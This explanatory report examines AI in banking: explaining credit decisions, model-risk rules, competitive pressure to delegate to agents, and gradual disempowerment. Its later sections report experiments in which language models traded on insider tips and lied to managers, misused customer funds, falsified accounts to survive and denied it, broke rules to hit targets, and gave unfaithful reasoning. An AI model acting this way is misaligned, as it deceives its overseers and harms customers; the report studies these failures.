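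The lender can now say that debt mattered somewhat more than the new job. But neither alone would have led to a refusal, since the estimate would have been 6% with only the heavy debt and 5% with only the new job. Five of the 8 points arise only when the two occur together, and the method simply splits those five equally between them.

The answer also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. If the lender compares the applicant with someone who also has a new job but owes only $4,000, the gap is 7 points and debt accounts for all of it. A model with 20 inputs would have more than a million mixtures, so software often tries only a sample and estimates the rest.

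A counterfactual explanation looks for a small change that would have reversed the decision. If the model's estimate would have been 7.6% with a debt of $7,000, or 7.8% after two years in the job, the lender can tell the applicant that either change would have been enough. This is more useful to someone who wants to apply again. However, it describes how the model behaves, and the model's estimate may differ from the real risk. If the applicant borrows $5,000 from a relative to pay down the debt, the estimate will fall even though the applicant owes as much as before. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time the applicant returns.

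None of these methods explains why heavy debt combined with a new job raises the model's risk estimate so much. Perhaps people who borrow heavily around a change of job are often covering a gap in their pay, or perhaps most of the borrowers like this in the lender's data worked for one retailer that later collapsed. The table, the attributions and the counterfactuals would be identical in either case. The estimate may well hold next year if the reason is gaps in pay, but probably won't if it is the retailer's collapse. In Brunnermeier's terms, the lender understands which changes would have got this loan approved but does not understand how such borrowers would repay in a different economy.

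Explaining individual decisions also does not show how the model behaves overall. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the AI Consortium, which the Bank of England and the FCA set up in May 2025, discussed this difference. A lender could explain each of ten thousand refusals and still not know what its model would do with an unusual applicant or in a recession.

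The law often requires an explanation only of the individual decision. US lenders must send refused applicants an adverse action notice giving the main reasons. "High existing debt" and "short time in current job" might be acceptable reasons, although they would not tell the applicant that the combination mattered. A framework for US bank examiners rates AI uses partly on whether staff can trace an output to reasons good enough for such a notice, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

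### Written reasoning and internal mechanisms

A lender that used an LLM could ask it to explain a decision. Many LLMs also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text is easy to read and may expose a false assumption or an arithmetic error. One member of the AI Consortium thought that following an LLM's reasoning could help firms see how its decisions had changed during development.

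An LLM produces its explanation in the same way as any other text. Brunnermeier describes the written reasoning as another output, with no guarantee that it matches the computation behind the answer. He says people should test whether the reasoning is faithful by varying the inputs, observing the model's behaviour or examining its internal workings. For example, a lender could give the model two copies of an application that differ only in the applicant's first name. If the decision changed while the stated reason remained "high existing debt", the reason would be incomplete at best.

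Experiments of this kind have found large gaps. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions and looked at the cases in which a model had evidently used the hint. Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. These percentages are a poor guide to newer models, but they show that fluent reasoning can omit something that affected the answer. Firms therefore still have to test each new model, and Brunnermeier's 2026 paper treats faithfulness as something for them to establish case by case.

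Other researchers look inside the model for the features and pathways that produced an answer, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found patterns of activity in one of its models that matched recognisable ideas, including the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team strengthened the bridge pattern, the model began to mention the bridge in answers to unrelated questions, which is good evidence that the pattern affected what it wrote.

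The following year, Anthropic researchers traced how a model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. The researchers said their tools gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

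This work could eventually give banks a deeper account of a model's decisions than attributions and counterfactuals do. For now, a bank that sends requests to a supplier's model usually cannot inspect its internals. Even with a full trace of one answer, the bank would still have to work out how the model would behave in untested circumstances.

### How banks check their models

Banks already manage the risk that their models may be wrong, a practice called model risk management. The Federal Reserve and two other federal banking agencies jointly issued the current US guidance on 17 April 2026. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes three main components of validation, the process of checking whether a model performs as expected.

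The first is conceptual soundness, or whether the design, data and assumptions make sense. A reviewer of the loan model might ask why debt and a new job should be so dangerous together, and would discover the collapsed retailer if the records were good enough. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. If 1,000 borrowers each have an estimated 5% chance of default, about 50 should default, and if 80 do, something is probably wrong. Ongoing monitoring repeats these checks as customers, products and the economy change. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

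Outcomes analysis misses part of a lending model's performance, because the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. It is therefore much easier for the bank to discover that the model approves too many bad borrowers than that it refuses good ones. To judge the refusals, the bank has to rely more on assessing conceptual soundness, which is the part of validation that complex AI makes hardest.

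This difficulty led to the complaint at the Bank of England's roundtables in late 2025 that tracing inputs to outputs no longer worked for complex AI. The Bank held one roundtable each with global banks, smaller and UK-focused banks, and insurers. Several participants said that their usual way of validating models would not be sustainable as firms made more use of AI agents and generative AI, which produces text and other content.

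LLMs are harder to check than traditional credit scorecards, partly because they are so much larger. A scorecard might have 15 questions with five possible answers each, and award points for every answer. A validator can read all 75 point values in an afternoon and judge whether each is reasonable. An LLM may have many billions of internal numbers, few of which mean anything alone, and its input can be any text. An LLM agent might also search a database, read the result and then choose what to do next. Nobody can list in advance all the routes from input to action.

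The firms had an interest in the answer, since validation costs money and delays new products. The discussions were also anonymous, so outsiders can't tell which firms held which view. But many participants supported the existing British approach, and several wanted more testing and monitoring, so they were not simply asking for lighter rules.

Testing can show a good deal about how a system behaves without explaining why it behaves that way. If an agent handles 3,000 randomly chosen payments without a mistake, its true error rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At a million payments a month, that still allows for up to about 1,000 errors a month. The result applies only while the live payments resemble those in the test and the agent stays the same. AI Consortium members noted that suppliers often change their models at short notice and that firms have limited control over this.

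### What the current rules require

The main guidance from US regulators, issued in April 2026, leaves out the most difficult systems. It covers statistical models and other AI but explicitly excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. Banks must rely on their general risk controls for those. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, introduced the guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice that also withdrew the version in force since 2011. The OCC said the regulators would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

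The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They also accept that examining a model's theoretical design may sometimes be impractical, and suggest using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with others instead.

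In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, which applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to consider the possible consequences of a system's failure before its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Following a 2026 executive order, the OCC calls all the technologies previously known as AI "Super Intelligence".

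According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises in its framework that checking a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or updates change its behaviour. Steptoe also notes that the framework creates no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends that banks keep enough evidence to reconstruct important actions, including the AI's inputs and the other software it used. Such records would help a bank establish what an agent did, even if the bank could not explain why.

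Britain, by contrast, applies one set of principles to all kinds of model. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, wrote them to suit any technology but deliberately included factors that matter for AI, as Financial Institutions News reports. When the PRA published the principles, it applied them only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, according to its *PS6/23*. It expects other banks to manage the risks of their models too, but without the same detailed principles.

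How the British principles apply to LLMs is still partly unsettled. The PRA discussed the use of AI under these principles with 21 firms in October 2025 (PRA, 2025). In February 2026 the AI Consortium was still considering how the principles should cover the separate parts of a generative system, such as the instructions a firm gives it and the software that fetches documents.

The FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex AI in technical detail. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA wants customers to know when a firm is using AI, what the AI does, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. This would help the refused applicant challenge the decision, but it would not help the lender find out whether the model had learned about gaps in pay or about one failed retailer.

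### Did anyone understand finance before?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted in August 2026 that within a decade no human would understand the financial system, a forecast that Brunnermeier quoted on his slides at Jackson Hole. One objection is that no human understands it now. Raghuram Rajan, an economist and former head of India's central bank, raised a version of this objection at the same meeting in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*. He asked whether people are any easier to explain than AI, and whether asymmetric understanding would make an already complicated world different in kind.

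Rajan argues that finance has ways of coping with behaviour that nobody can explain. A lender can lend $120,000 against a $200,000 house without knowing much about why the borrower might stop paying. Similarly, a bank's capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. Traders who borrow must put up margin, a deposit that protects the lender if their bets go wrong. Supervisors and competition limit the damage that any one firm can do. Rajan also expects people to have help from AI, so a human trader may not face an AI trader alone.

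In the past, people had what Brunnermeier calls a societal understanding of the financial system. No one person understood the whole system, but somebody understood each part, and others could question that person and penalize a bad answer. A bank's chief executive might not know how a complicated bond worked, but the person who designed it could explain the terms to an auditor or a court. If an AI system designs and trades the bond for reasons nobody can reconstruct, there may be no such person to question.

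The history of finance supports this reply only in part. Knight Capital's engineers could read all of their own code and investigators could question them afterwards, which is largely why the cause of its losses is clear. Before the 2008 crisis, plenty of experts could answer questions about mortgage securities, but many of them were wrong about how borrowers would behave if house prices fell across the country. By Brunnermeier's own definition, society did not understand those securities, even though many people could explain the contracts. People's understanding of the financial system was therefore already incomplete, and AI might reduce it further.

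Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people, too, often give confident but mistaken reasons for their choices. A loan officer may refuse an applicant out of fatigue but sincerely believe the reason was the applicant's debts. The lender cannot rerun the officer's decision with one fact changed, but it can do this thousands of times with a saved AI model. This could make a fixed model with a narrow job, such as scoring small loans, easier to check than the person it replaced.

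AI compares less favourably with human staff as systems gain more freedom to act. Banks have centuries of experience with greedy, frightened and dishonest employees, and know roughly which incentives and checks work on them. They have only a few years' experience with AI agents, whose behaviour can change with a new instruction or a supplier's update. A bank can discipline a loan officer, but it can only hold the people in charge of an agent responsible, and they may not know why the agent acted.

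Rajan's safeguards also depend partly on understanding the financial system. Collateral protects a lender only if it keeps enough of its value, and a bank must estimate its possible losses before deciding how much capital to hold. It usually makes those estimates with models of how borrowers and markets behave. If AI agents changed that behaviour in ways the models missed, the bank could hold too little capital without knowing it. A large safety margin would help, but the bank would then lend less or charge more for loans.

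Using one's own AI would also help, but its owner would have to trust one system's account of another. Brunnermeier expects central banks to be at a disadvantage even if they use AI themselves, though he argues this from theory and has no data. He says researchers still need to develop a measure of the gap between what AI systems understand and what society understands. Until they do, neither he nor Rajan can show how wide that gap has become in finance.

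## Why do firms hand over control of systems they do not fully understand?

A bank may have good commercial reasons to give an AI system more authority even if it finds the system hard to understand. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), the economists Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that the pressure to do so comes mostly from competition. They argue that banks using AI gain an immediate advantage in trading, customer service and managing risk and cash, so rivals must follow or lose market share, and some could fail.

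Suppose a bank keeps £2 billion in cash in case many depositors withdraw at once. It has an AI agent manage this cash, and the agent forecasts withdrawals more accurately than the staff did, so the bank decides it can safely lend out £100 million of it. If loans earn two percentage points more than cash, the bank makes an extra £2 million a year and can use some of that to offer cheaper mortgages. Rivals lose customers unless they find a similar saving, and they can see themselves losing customers without understanding the agent.

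Danielsson and Uthemann give no figures for the size of such gains. Very few of the British firms surveyed in 2026 had given agents broad autonomy, so firms were still cautious despite the pressure.

### Two banks

In a simple example, two similar banks each decide whether to let an agent manage their cash without a person's approval. A bank that delegates alone wins customers from the other, but if both delegate, neither gains customers and both lose money from the agents' mistakes and a less predictable market. The table gives invented figures for each bank's yearly profit, in millions of pounds.

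| | Bank B is cautious | Bank B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A is cautious | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| Bank A delegates | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If Bank B is cautious, Bank A earns £4 million by delegating and £3 million by being cautious. If Bank B delegates, Bank A earns £2 million by delegating and £1 million by being cautious. Whatever Bank B does, Bank A earns more by delegating, and the same is true for Bank B. Both therefore delegate and earn £2 million each, although they would have earned £3 million each if both had been cautious.

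Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses a game with the same payoff ranking to model people who choose between checking an AI system's work where it matters and delegating as much as possible to get more done.

The dilemma exists only because both banks are worse off when both delegate. If the agents made few mistakes and cut costs so much that both banks earned £5 million, both would delegate and gain, and competition would have spread a useful technology. Danielsson and Uthemann's claim that rivals must follow is consistent with both a harmful and a beneficial outcome.

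Real banks also face this choice again every year. Two banks could each stay cautious for as long as the other did, and delegate permanently if the other delegated. A bank that delegated first would then earn £1 million more in the first year and £1 million less in every later year. It would be worse off overall if it valued a pound of next year's profit at more than 50p today. But each bank would need to know what the other was doing, and among fifty banks, a single one that delegated could lead the rest to follow. Competition law may also prevent banks from agreeing to hold back.

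### Changing the payoffs

The law can make delegation less attractive by making a bank pay for the harm its agent does. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance each year of causing £30 million of harm to outsiders. If the bank must pay for all of it, delegating costs an expected £1.5 million a year. If the other bank is cautious, a bank then earns £2.5 million by delegating and £3 million by staying cautious. If the other bank delegates, it earns £0.5 million by delegating and £1 million by staying cautious. Both banks therefore stay cautious. But if they expect to pay for only half the harm, the expected cost falls to £0.75 million and both delegate again.

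Danielsson and Uthemann expect that it will be difficult, and often impossible, to tell whether the bank, its supplier, individual executives or the model's developers were responsible for a bad outcome. British regulators hold that an AI system's autonomy does not reduce the legal duties of the firm that deploys it, which would leave more of the cost with the bank. Even so, shareholders can't lose more than they have invested, so a bank may give too little weight to the risk of a disaster large enough to bankrupt it.

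A capital charge takes effect before anything goes wrong. A regulator could require a delegating bank to replace £20 million of borrowing with shareholders' money. If that money costs six percentage points more than borrowing, the bank pays an extra £1.2 million a year, which is enough to make caution the better choice in this example. But Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI is very good at finding ways to achieve the same economic result with a lower capital charge.

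A shared rule could require both banks to have a person approve every large transfer, and each would then earn £3 million. If the rule covered only one bank, that bank would earn £1 million and its rival £4 million. A national rule therefore works less well when customers can move to foreign banks or lightly regulated companies.

Whether a firm delegates can also depend on what other firms do, because courts often judge carelessness partly by comparing a firm with others in its industry. Suppose a bank faces legal costs averaging £2 million a year if it delegates and its rival does not, but none if both delegate. Each bank then does best by copying its rival, so either caution or delegation can last once it is established. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* models norms for using AI in small groups in the same way, and proposes that institutions set them from above. Rules introduced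 early might therefore need less enforcement later.

Danielsson and Uthemann think authorities can do little or nothing to slow private firms' move to autonomous AI. This seems too strong. They are right that penalties mean nothing to an algorithm, but penalties do matter to the bank that decides whether to use it.

### How delegation can feed on itself

Brunnermeier describes two loops that could strengthen this pressure. In one, which he calls the Learning Loop, AI companies learn from how customers use their systems. The systems improve, their advantage over people grows, and customers delegate more.

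He links this to an idea from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. Buyers of information traditionally had to pay before they knew what it contained. A bank that asks a supplier's model to check its plan for selling £500 million of bonds reveals the plan before it gets an answer. The supplier may gradually learn what used to give the bank an edge. Contracts can limit this, and many suppliers promise not to train their models on business customers' data, but suppliers can still learn which tasks customers delegate.

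In the Complexity Loop, many AI agents that people can't explain react to one another, which makes the market harder to understand. A bond trader who used to know roughly how prices would respond to a large sale can't rely as much on experience. The trader therefore hands over more decisions to an agent, whose trades make the market even harder for everyone else to understand.

In the two-bank example, this loop would make caution less profitable as delegation spread. If a cautious bank's profit when its rival delegates fell from £1 million to nothing, a penalty would have to exceed £2 million, instead of £1 million, to stop the bank from delegating too. Rules that were strict enough at first could become too weak even if nobody changed them.

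The loops remain a hypothesis, since Brunnermeier does not measure either of them. Reuters' *At Jackson Hole, global central bankers glimpse dystopian AI future* (2026) described his paper as philosophical and mostly without equations. He also recognises that AI could counter the loops by helping people check information, and notes that Go players became better and more original after AlphaGo's victory. He expects AI to set back societal understanding at first, but thinks that understanding could recover as people learn and build new institutions. In his view, society should keep the gap between AI and human understanding from growing too wide, which it could do by improving understanding as well as by slowing innovation.

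### The costs that no firm counts

In the original two-bank example, delegating raises Bank A's profit by £1 million and lowers Bank B's by £2 million, whether or not Bank B also delegates. Economists call a cost that a decision imposes on others an externality. In a real market, depositors, borrowers and taxpayers could also bear some of this cost.

Brunnermeier argues that companies developing AI do not take into account the damage their innovations may do to societal understanding, and that they may underestimate how dependent society will become on their products. The pace of innovation that is best for each company can therefore differ from the pace that is best for everyone. Before the 1987 crash, pension funds similarly planned their own sales without allowing for what other funds would have to sell.

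Delegation can also benefit other people. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which people negotiating in groups could use AI as an adviser, as a coach or as a delegate that made proposals for them. The delegate produced better results than the other two, although all three used the same model. In the games that offered a delegate, people who did not use it gained slightly more on average (0.218) than those who did (0.201). The groups would have done better if people had been less reluctant to give up decisions. These negotiations, in which everyone could gain, might resemble a bank and a borrower negotiating a new repayment plan, but they are a poor model of two traders betting against each other.

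### From one bank to a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument about competition to the economy, culture and government. It starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. People influence institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by doing the work, because an institution that depends on its workers, customers and taxpayers can't ignore them completely.

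A bank that wants to sell customers an unsuitable investment needs employees to design, approve and sell it. Any of them might object, resign or tell a journalist. If AI agents do the work, this informal check disappears, although the law and the board of directors remain. The check was never very reliable. Before 2016, employees of the US bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened perhaps millions of accounts that customers had not authorised.

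Kulveit and colleagues argue that as institutions rely less on people, people become less able to keep those institutions working in human interests. Where an institution already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Changes in one area can also weaken control in another. For example, a company that grows rich through AI could use its money to influence politicians, who could then relax the rules that limit it. Kulveit and colleagues believe this process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

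Finance is only a small part of their argument. They cite trading as an area where automated systems already make economic decisions, and expect AI to become better and faster than people at choosing investments. Companies that required strict human oversight could then lose business to those that gave AI more freedom.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper mainly about national security, reaches a similar conclusion. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI. They expect AI systems to begin with emails and administration and go on to supervise whole departments. Each handover saves time or money, and once AI sets the pace of business, people need more AI to keep up. They argue that removing AI from essential markets would eventually risk collapse. They describe this as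 a possible future and offer no evidence that any market has reached it.

A bank's treasury department could hand over control in small steps over a few years. At first, an AI agent forecasts the bank's cash needs and a person decides how much to borrow. After a good year, the bank lets the agent arrange overnight loans of up to £5 million. After another, it raises the limit to £50 million and has staff review only one loan in twenty. Two people retire and the bank does not replace them. Each step is reasonable, but the treasurer, who is still formally in charge, may no longer be able to tell whether the agent's borrowing plan is sensible.

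*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. The treasurer's position would not meet this definition, because the bank could still lower the limit and hire more staff.

People and AI systems may also work together for a long time before agents run anything alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Such teams could win because they are more efficient, even as their work drifts away from what people value. A loan officer might approve every decision but rely on the model's judgement more often than their own.

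### Objections and replies

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He expects many people and companies to own AI systems, which would check one another. He argues that an individual has always been almost powerless against a society united against them, but that societies rarely unite this way. He sees no good reason to expect AI systems to do so either, particularly across rival countries.

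The argument does not depend on collusion, however. The two banks in the example end up worse off because they cannot cooperate. Cowen's point about ownership is stronger in finance. A bank that nobody understands may lose business if customers can easily move to one whose decisions they understand.

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as very rough notes, AI researcher Tom Davidson questions the economic part of the argument. He argues that even if people stopped earning wages, some would still own shares and other assets, and AI could invest for them. This could concentrate wealth, but it would not disempower everyone. Governments could also tax any income that AI systems earned. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, also argues for taxing and redistributing AI income, and notes that people could still vote and regulate.

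Kulveit and colleagues reply that relying on the state in this way only shifts the burden, since people would depend on the government to protect their property and distribute the money while the government depended less on their work. Formal rights can also outlast real influence. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has no say in how ministers spend it. But British monarchs lost that power partly through civil war and revolution, so their history is weak evidence that people lose power without noticing.

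Davidson also doubts that competition alone would disempower everyone if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies would have trustworthy AI advice, repeated chances to cooperate, and strong reasons to protect their own power. He guesses that this outcome is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. He adds that handing decisions to a well-behaved and more competent system could be good for people, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. But when he tried to build the best case for the argument, he found it more convincing than he expected.

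These objections are weaker against the narrower worry about finance. Shareholders can own a bank and collect its profits without being able to predict, stop or correct what its agents do. A market could become hard to control for a few years even if every agent served its owner faithfully. Cooperation is also harder among hundreds of banks and funds than among the handful of leaders Davidson has in mind.

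In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that accounts like this one pay too little attention to how people respond. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, so they depict society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In practice, people organise, resist and change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI's influence, but warn that firms and governments will have incentives to evade them. Jedlička's criticism shows that the outcome is not inevitable, but it is harder to say whether opposition would be strong enough or come soon enough.

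### What holds firms back

Most firms already face some obstacles to delegation. Their risk departments can delay or block a system they cannot validate, and executives may not want to answer for decisions they did not make. Building a high-quality system in-house can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to Danielsson and Uthemann. Smaller banks can avoid most of that cost by buying from a supplier, so the cost may do more to increase their dependence on suppliers than to stop them from delegating.

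The cost of mistakes can also deter firms from delegating, but less so as agents become more reliable. Suppose an agent would save a bank £400,000 a year in staff costs but require £250,000 a year in software and checks. If there is also a 1-in-200 chance each year of a £50 million loss, the expected cost of mistakes is another £250,000, so delegating loses the bank £100,000 a year on average. If a better model halves the risk, delegating gains the bank £25,000 a year on average, although the worst possible loss is still £50 million.

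People can also become less willing to delegate as they gain experience. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 45% to 86% of participants used an algorithm to help set prices, depending on the conditions and the stage of the experiment. More used it when it only recommended a price than when they had to hand over the decision completely. Use fell during the experiment, especially among those who had to hand over the decision. The participants had no shareholders demanding lower costs, so banks might behave differently.

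Customers can pressure banks not to hand over control. In the poll of British adults, few were willing to let an AI assistant move their savings. Jedlička points out that people act on what they believe about a situation, so a sound bank can fail because its customers think it is about to. If depositors came to distrust banks run by AI, a bank could lose money by delegating even if its agents worked perfectly. But if they came to trust agents more than bankers, a bank that kept its people in charge would lose deposits instead.

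## Do AI systems keep to the goals and limits they are given?

When a bank lets an AI agent arrange loans of up to £50 million, it assumes that the agent will pursue what the bank wants and stay within the limit. AI researchers call a system misaligned if its behaviour departs from the goals and limits that people intended for it. A misaligned system may be highly competent at achieving the wrong goal.

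### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

People may give an AI system a goal that poorly represents what they want. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) gives an example from the 1980s, when a program called EURISKO competed in a wargame between fleets. It beat its human opponents partly by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet stayed manoeuvrable. The organisers changed the rules after each victory, but EURISKO kept winning until they told its creator to stay away.

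Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover everything that might happen, and Danielsson and Uthemann see the instructions given to an AI system in the same way. Human employees fill many of the gaps in their instructions with general ideas they learned before they were hired, such as that cheating is wrong. LLMs have learned some of these ideas from text, but it is hard to know how far they will apply them in situations their training data did not cover.

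A system can also learn a different goal from the one its designers trained it to pursue. Brunnermeier imagines a trading system trained on data from decades of falling interest rates to earn the best return for the risk it takes. Existing bonds gain value when rates fall, because new bonds pay less, and bonds with many years left to run gain the most. The ten-year US Treasury yield fell from almost 16% in 1981 to about 0.5% in 2020, so buying long-term bonds was a good strategy for most of that time. The system might learn to hold long-term bonds whatever happens.

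While rates fall, a system with this learned goal makes the same trades as one with the intended goal, so no one can tell from its trading record which goal it has. The trades differ when rates rise, because the system with the learned goal would keep buying long-term bonds as they lose value. A portfolio that gains roughly 15% when rates fall by one percentage point loses roughly 30% when they rise by two.

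The example is hypothetical, and people make similar mistakes. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after buying large amounts of long-term bonds when interest rates were low. A bank could look for the problem by testing its system on simulated rate rises, but this works only for changes that somebody thinks to simulate.

### A risk limit that shows no risk

Banks often limit a trader's value-at-risk, the loss that a position should not exceed over a set period at a chosen level of confidence. If a portfolio has a one-day value-at-risk of $10 million at 99%, it should lose more than $10 million on at most one day in a hundred. Value-at-risk does not measure how large the losses on those days could be.

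Suppose a position has a 99.5% chance each day of gaining $0.6 million and a 0.5% chance of losing $100 million. Selling insurance against a market crash can produce a pattern like this. Because the chance of a loss is below 1%, the position's value-at-risk at 99% shows no loss. Its average profit is 0.995 × $0.6 million − 0.005 × $100 million, or about $97,000 a day. A system told to maximise return under a value-at-risk limit will therefore take the position, and the limit does not stop it from taking ten times as much.

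| | One position | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on most days | $0.6 million | $6 million |
| Loss on a bad day | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Value-at-risk at 99% | No loss | No loss |
| Average daily profit | $97,000 | $970,000 |

Over a year of 250 trading days, the chance of at least one bad day is 71%. In the 29% of years without one, the single position earns $150 million and looks safe.

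A better measure is expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. On the worst 1% of days, this position loses $100 million half the time and gains $0.6 million the other half, so its expected shortfall is $49.7 million. But the bank has to estimate that figure, and if it uses only the past 250 trading days, there is a 29% chance that none of them had a $100 million loss. The estimate would then show no loss either.

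Human traders found this kind of position long before AI. Brunnermeier points out that a system can do the same without intending to deceive anyone, because it is only pursuing the target it was set. He treats the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once it becomes a target. According to *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, developers already build value-at-risk limits into LLM trading systems, but researchers have rarely tested such risk controls separately from the rest of the system.

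### Limits in words and limits in software

A firm can write a limit into an agent's instructions and trust the agent to follow it, or have separate software block any order that would break it. *LiveMACE* (2026) describes LLM trading agents that had to keep any one holding to at most 15% of the portfolio and hold at least 10% in cash. One agent put exactly $1,500 of its $10,000 into the cryptocurrency ether. The price rose, and by late evening the holding had reached 15.69%. In another case, an agent wrongly reported that two holdings were over the limit and traded to correct the supposed breach.

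These errors were small, and the trades made to fix the imaginary breach happened to stay within the rules. But the errors show that an agent can follow a limit when it places an order and still exceed it hours later without doing anything.

*OpenPM* (2026), a system for testing AI portfolio managers, uses software to enforce limits. An LLM turns a customer's description of themselves, such as "a cautious retiree", into fixed numerical limits. A conservative portfolio may have at most 5% in any one company and must keep 10% in cash. If the description is unclear, the system uses a "balanced" setting that allows 10% in one company. A cautious retiree whose description was unclear could therefore end up with more risk than they wanted. Software can enforce only the numbers it receives, and it would also have enforced the value-at-risk limit in the earlier example.

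### The insider-trading experiment

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether an LLM would break a rule to make money. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play an investment manager at a fictional firm that was doing badly and needed profitable trades. Another trader there then gave the model a tip about an unannounced merger, which had come from a friend at one of the companies involved. Trading on such tips is illegal, and the model had been told that management would not approve of it.

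GPT-4 made the trade in about three-quarters of runs. It gave its manager a false explanation in roughly 90% of those runs, although nobody had told it to lie.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the prompt gave the model its role and its goal. The model traded on the tip much more often when its instructions encouraged profit than when they strongly discouraged insider trading. The experiment therefore shows that an LLM can carry out a coherent series of deceitful actions in a role-play, but not that the model came up with the intention to deceive. This is a fair criticism of claims about what the model "wanted", but it is less reassuring to a bank, which would also give its agent a role, a profit target and news about the firm's performance.

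In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on seven models that anyone can download, all well behind the best models of 2026. They ran each model 100 times under every combination of four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure. An agent working alone traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. In about 91% of those runs it hid the tip in its report, and it nearly always kept up the deception when its manager asked directly. Across all runs, 31% ended with the agent still deceiving its manager.

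The lower rate is not evidence of progress since GPT-4, because the models, instructions and pressures were different. The study does provide evidence that training can reduce deception. After Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none about trading, the share of runs that ended in continued deception fell from 31% to 16%. It fell to 6% after a second stage, in which a small model trained for honesty guided the others. Another AI model classified the answers, so some classifications may be wrong.

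### Customers' money and false accounts

*Chat Bankman-Fried*, by Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy (2024), tested twelve LLMs in a scenario based on the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had misused its customers' money. Each model was asked to run a firm that traded seashells for customers. The firm held $300,000, all of it belonging to customers. The model was instructed to maximise the firm's revenue and to use customers' money only for their orders. The head of the firm's trading division then asked to borrow customers' money, because otherwise the firm would miss a loan repayment and close.

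In 500 runs of the basic version, OpenAI's o1-preview agreed to lend some or all of the money 10% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o did so almost every time. Most of the models did so in at least three-quarters of runs, and their written answers often treated the misuse as another risk to weigh against the possible profit. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test were no less likely to misuse the money.

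In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), four LLMs acted as a company's financial manager, with their own survival at stake. All four reported the accounts correctly for the first two years, which were profitable. The company lost money over the next three years, and each model sometimes reported a profit instead. When the researchers asked about the false reports, three of the models denied changing the figures, even after seeing the evidence.

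### Do newer models do better?

Some newer models do much better, but the improvement is not consistent across models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models, several of them released in 2026, on 40 simulated jobs in which breaking a rule made it easier to hit a target. Only four of the jobs were in finance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 committed no deliberate violations in 80 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 committed them in 21.2% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 in 62.8%.

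Li and colleagues also compared newer models with their predecessors in nine product families. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. When asked afterwards, the models often judged their own actions unethical, so they could recognise the rules they had broken.

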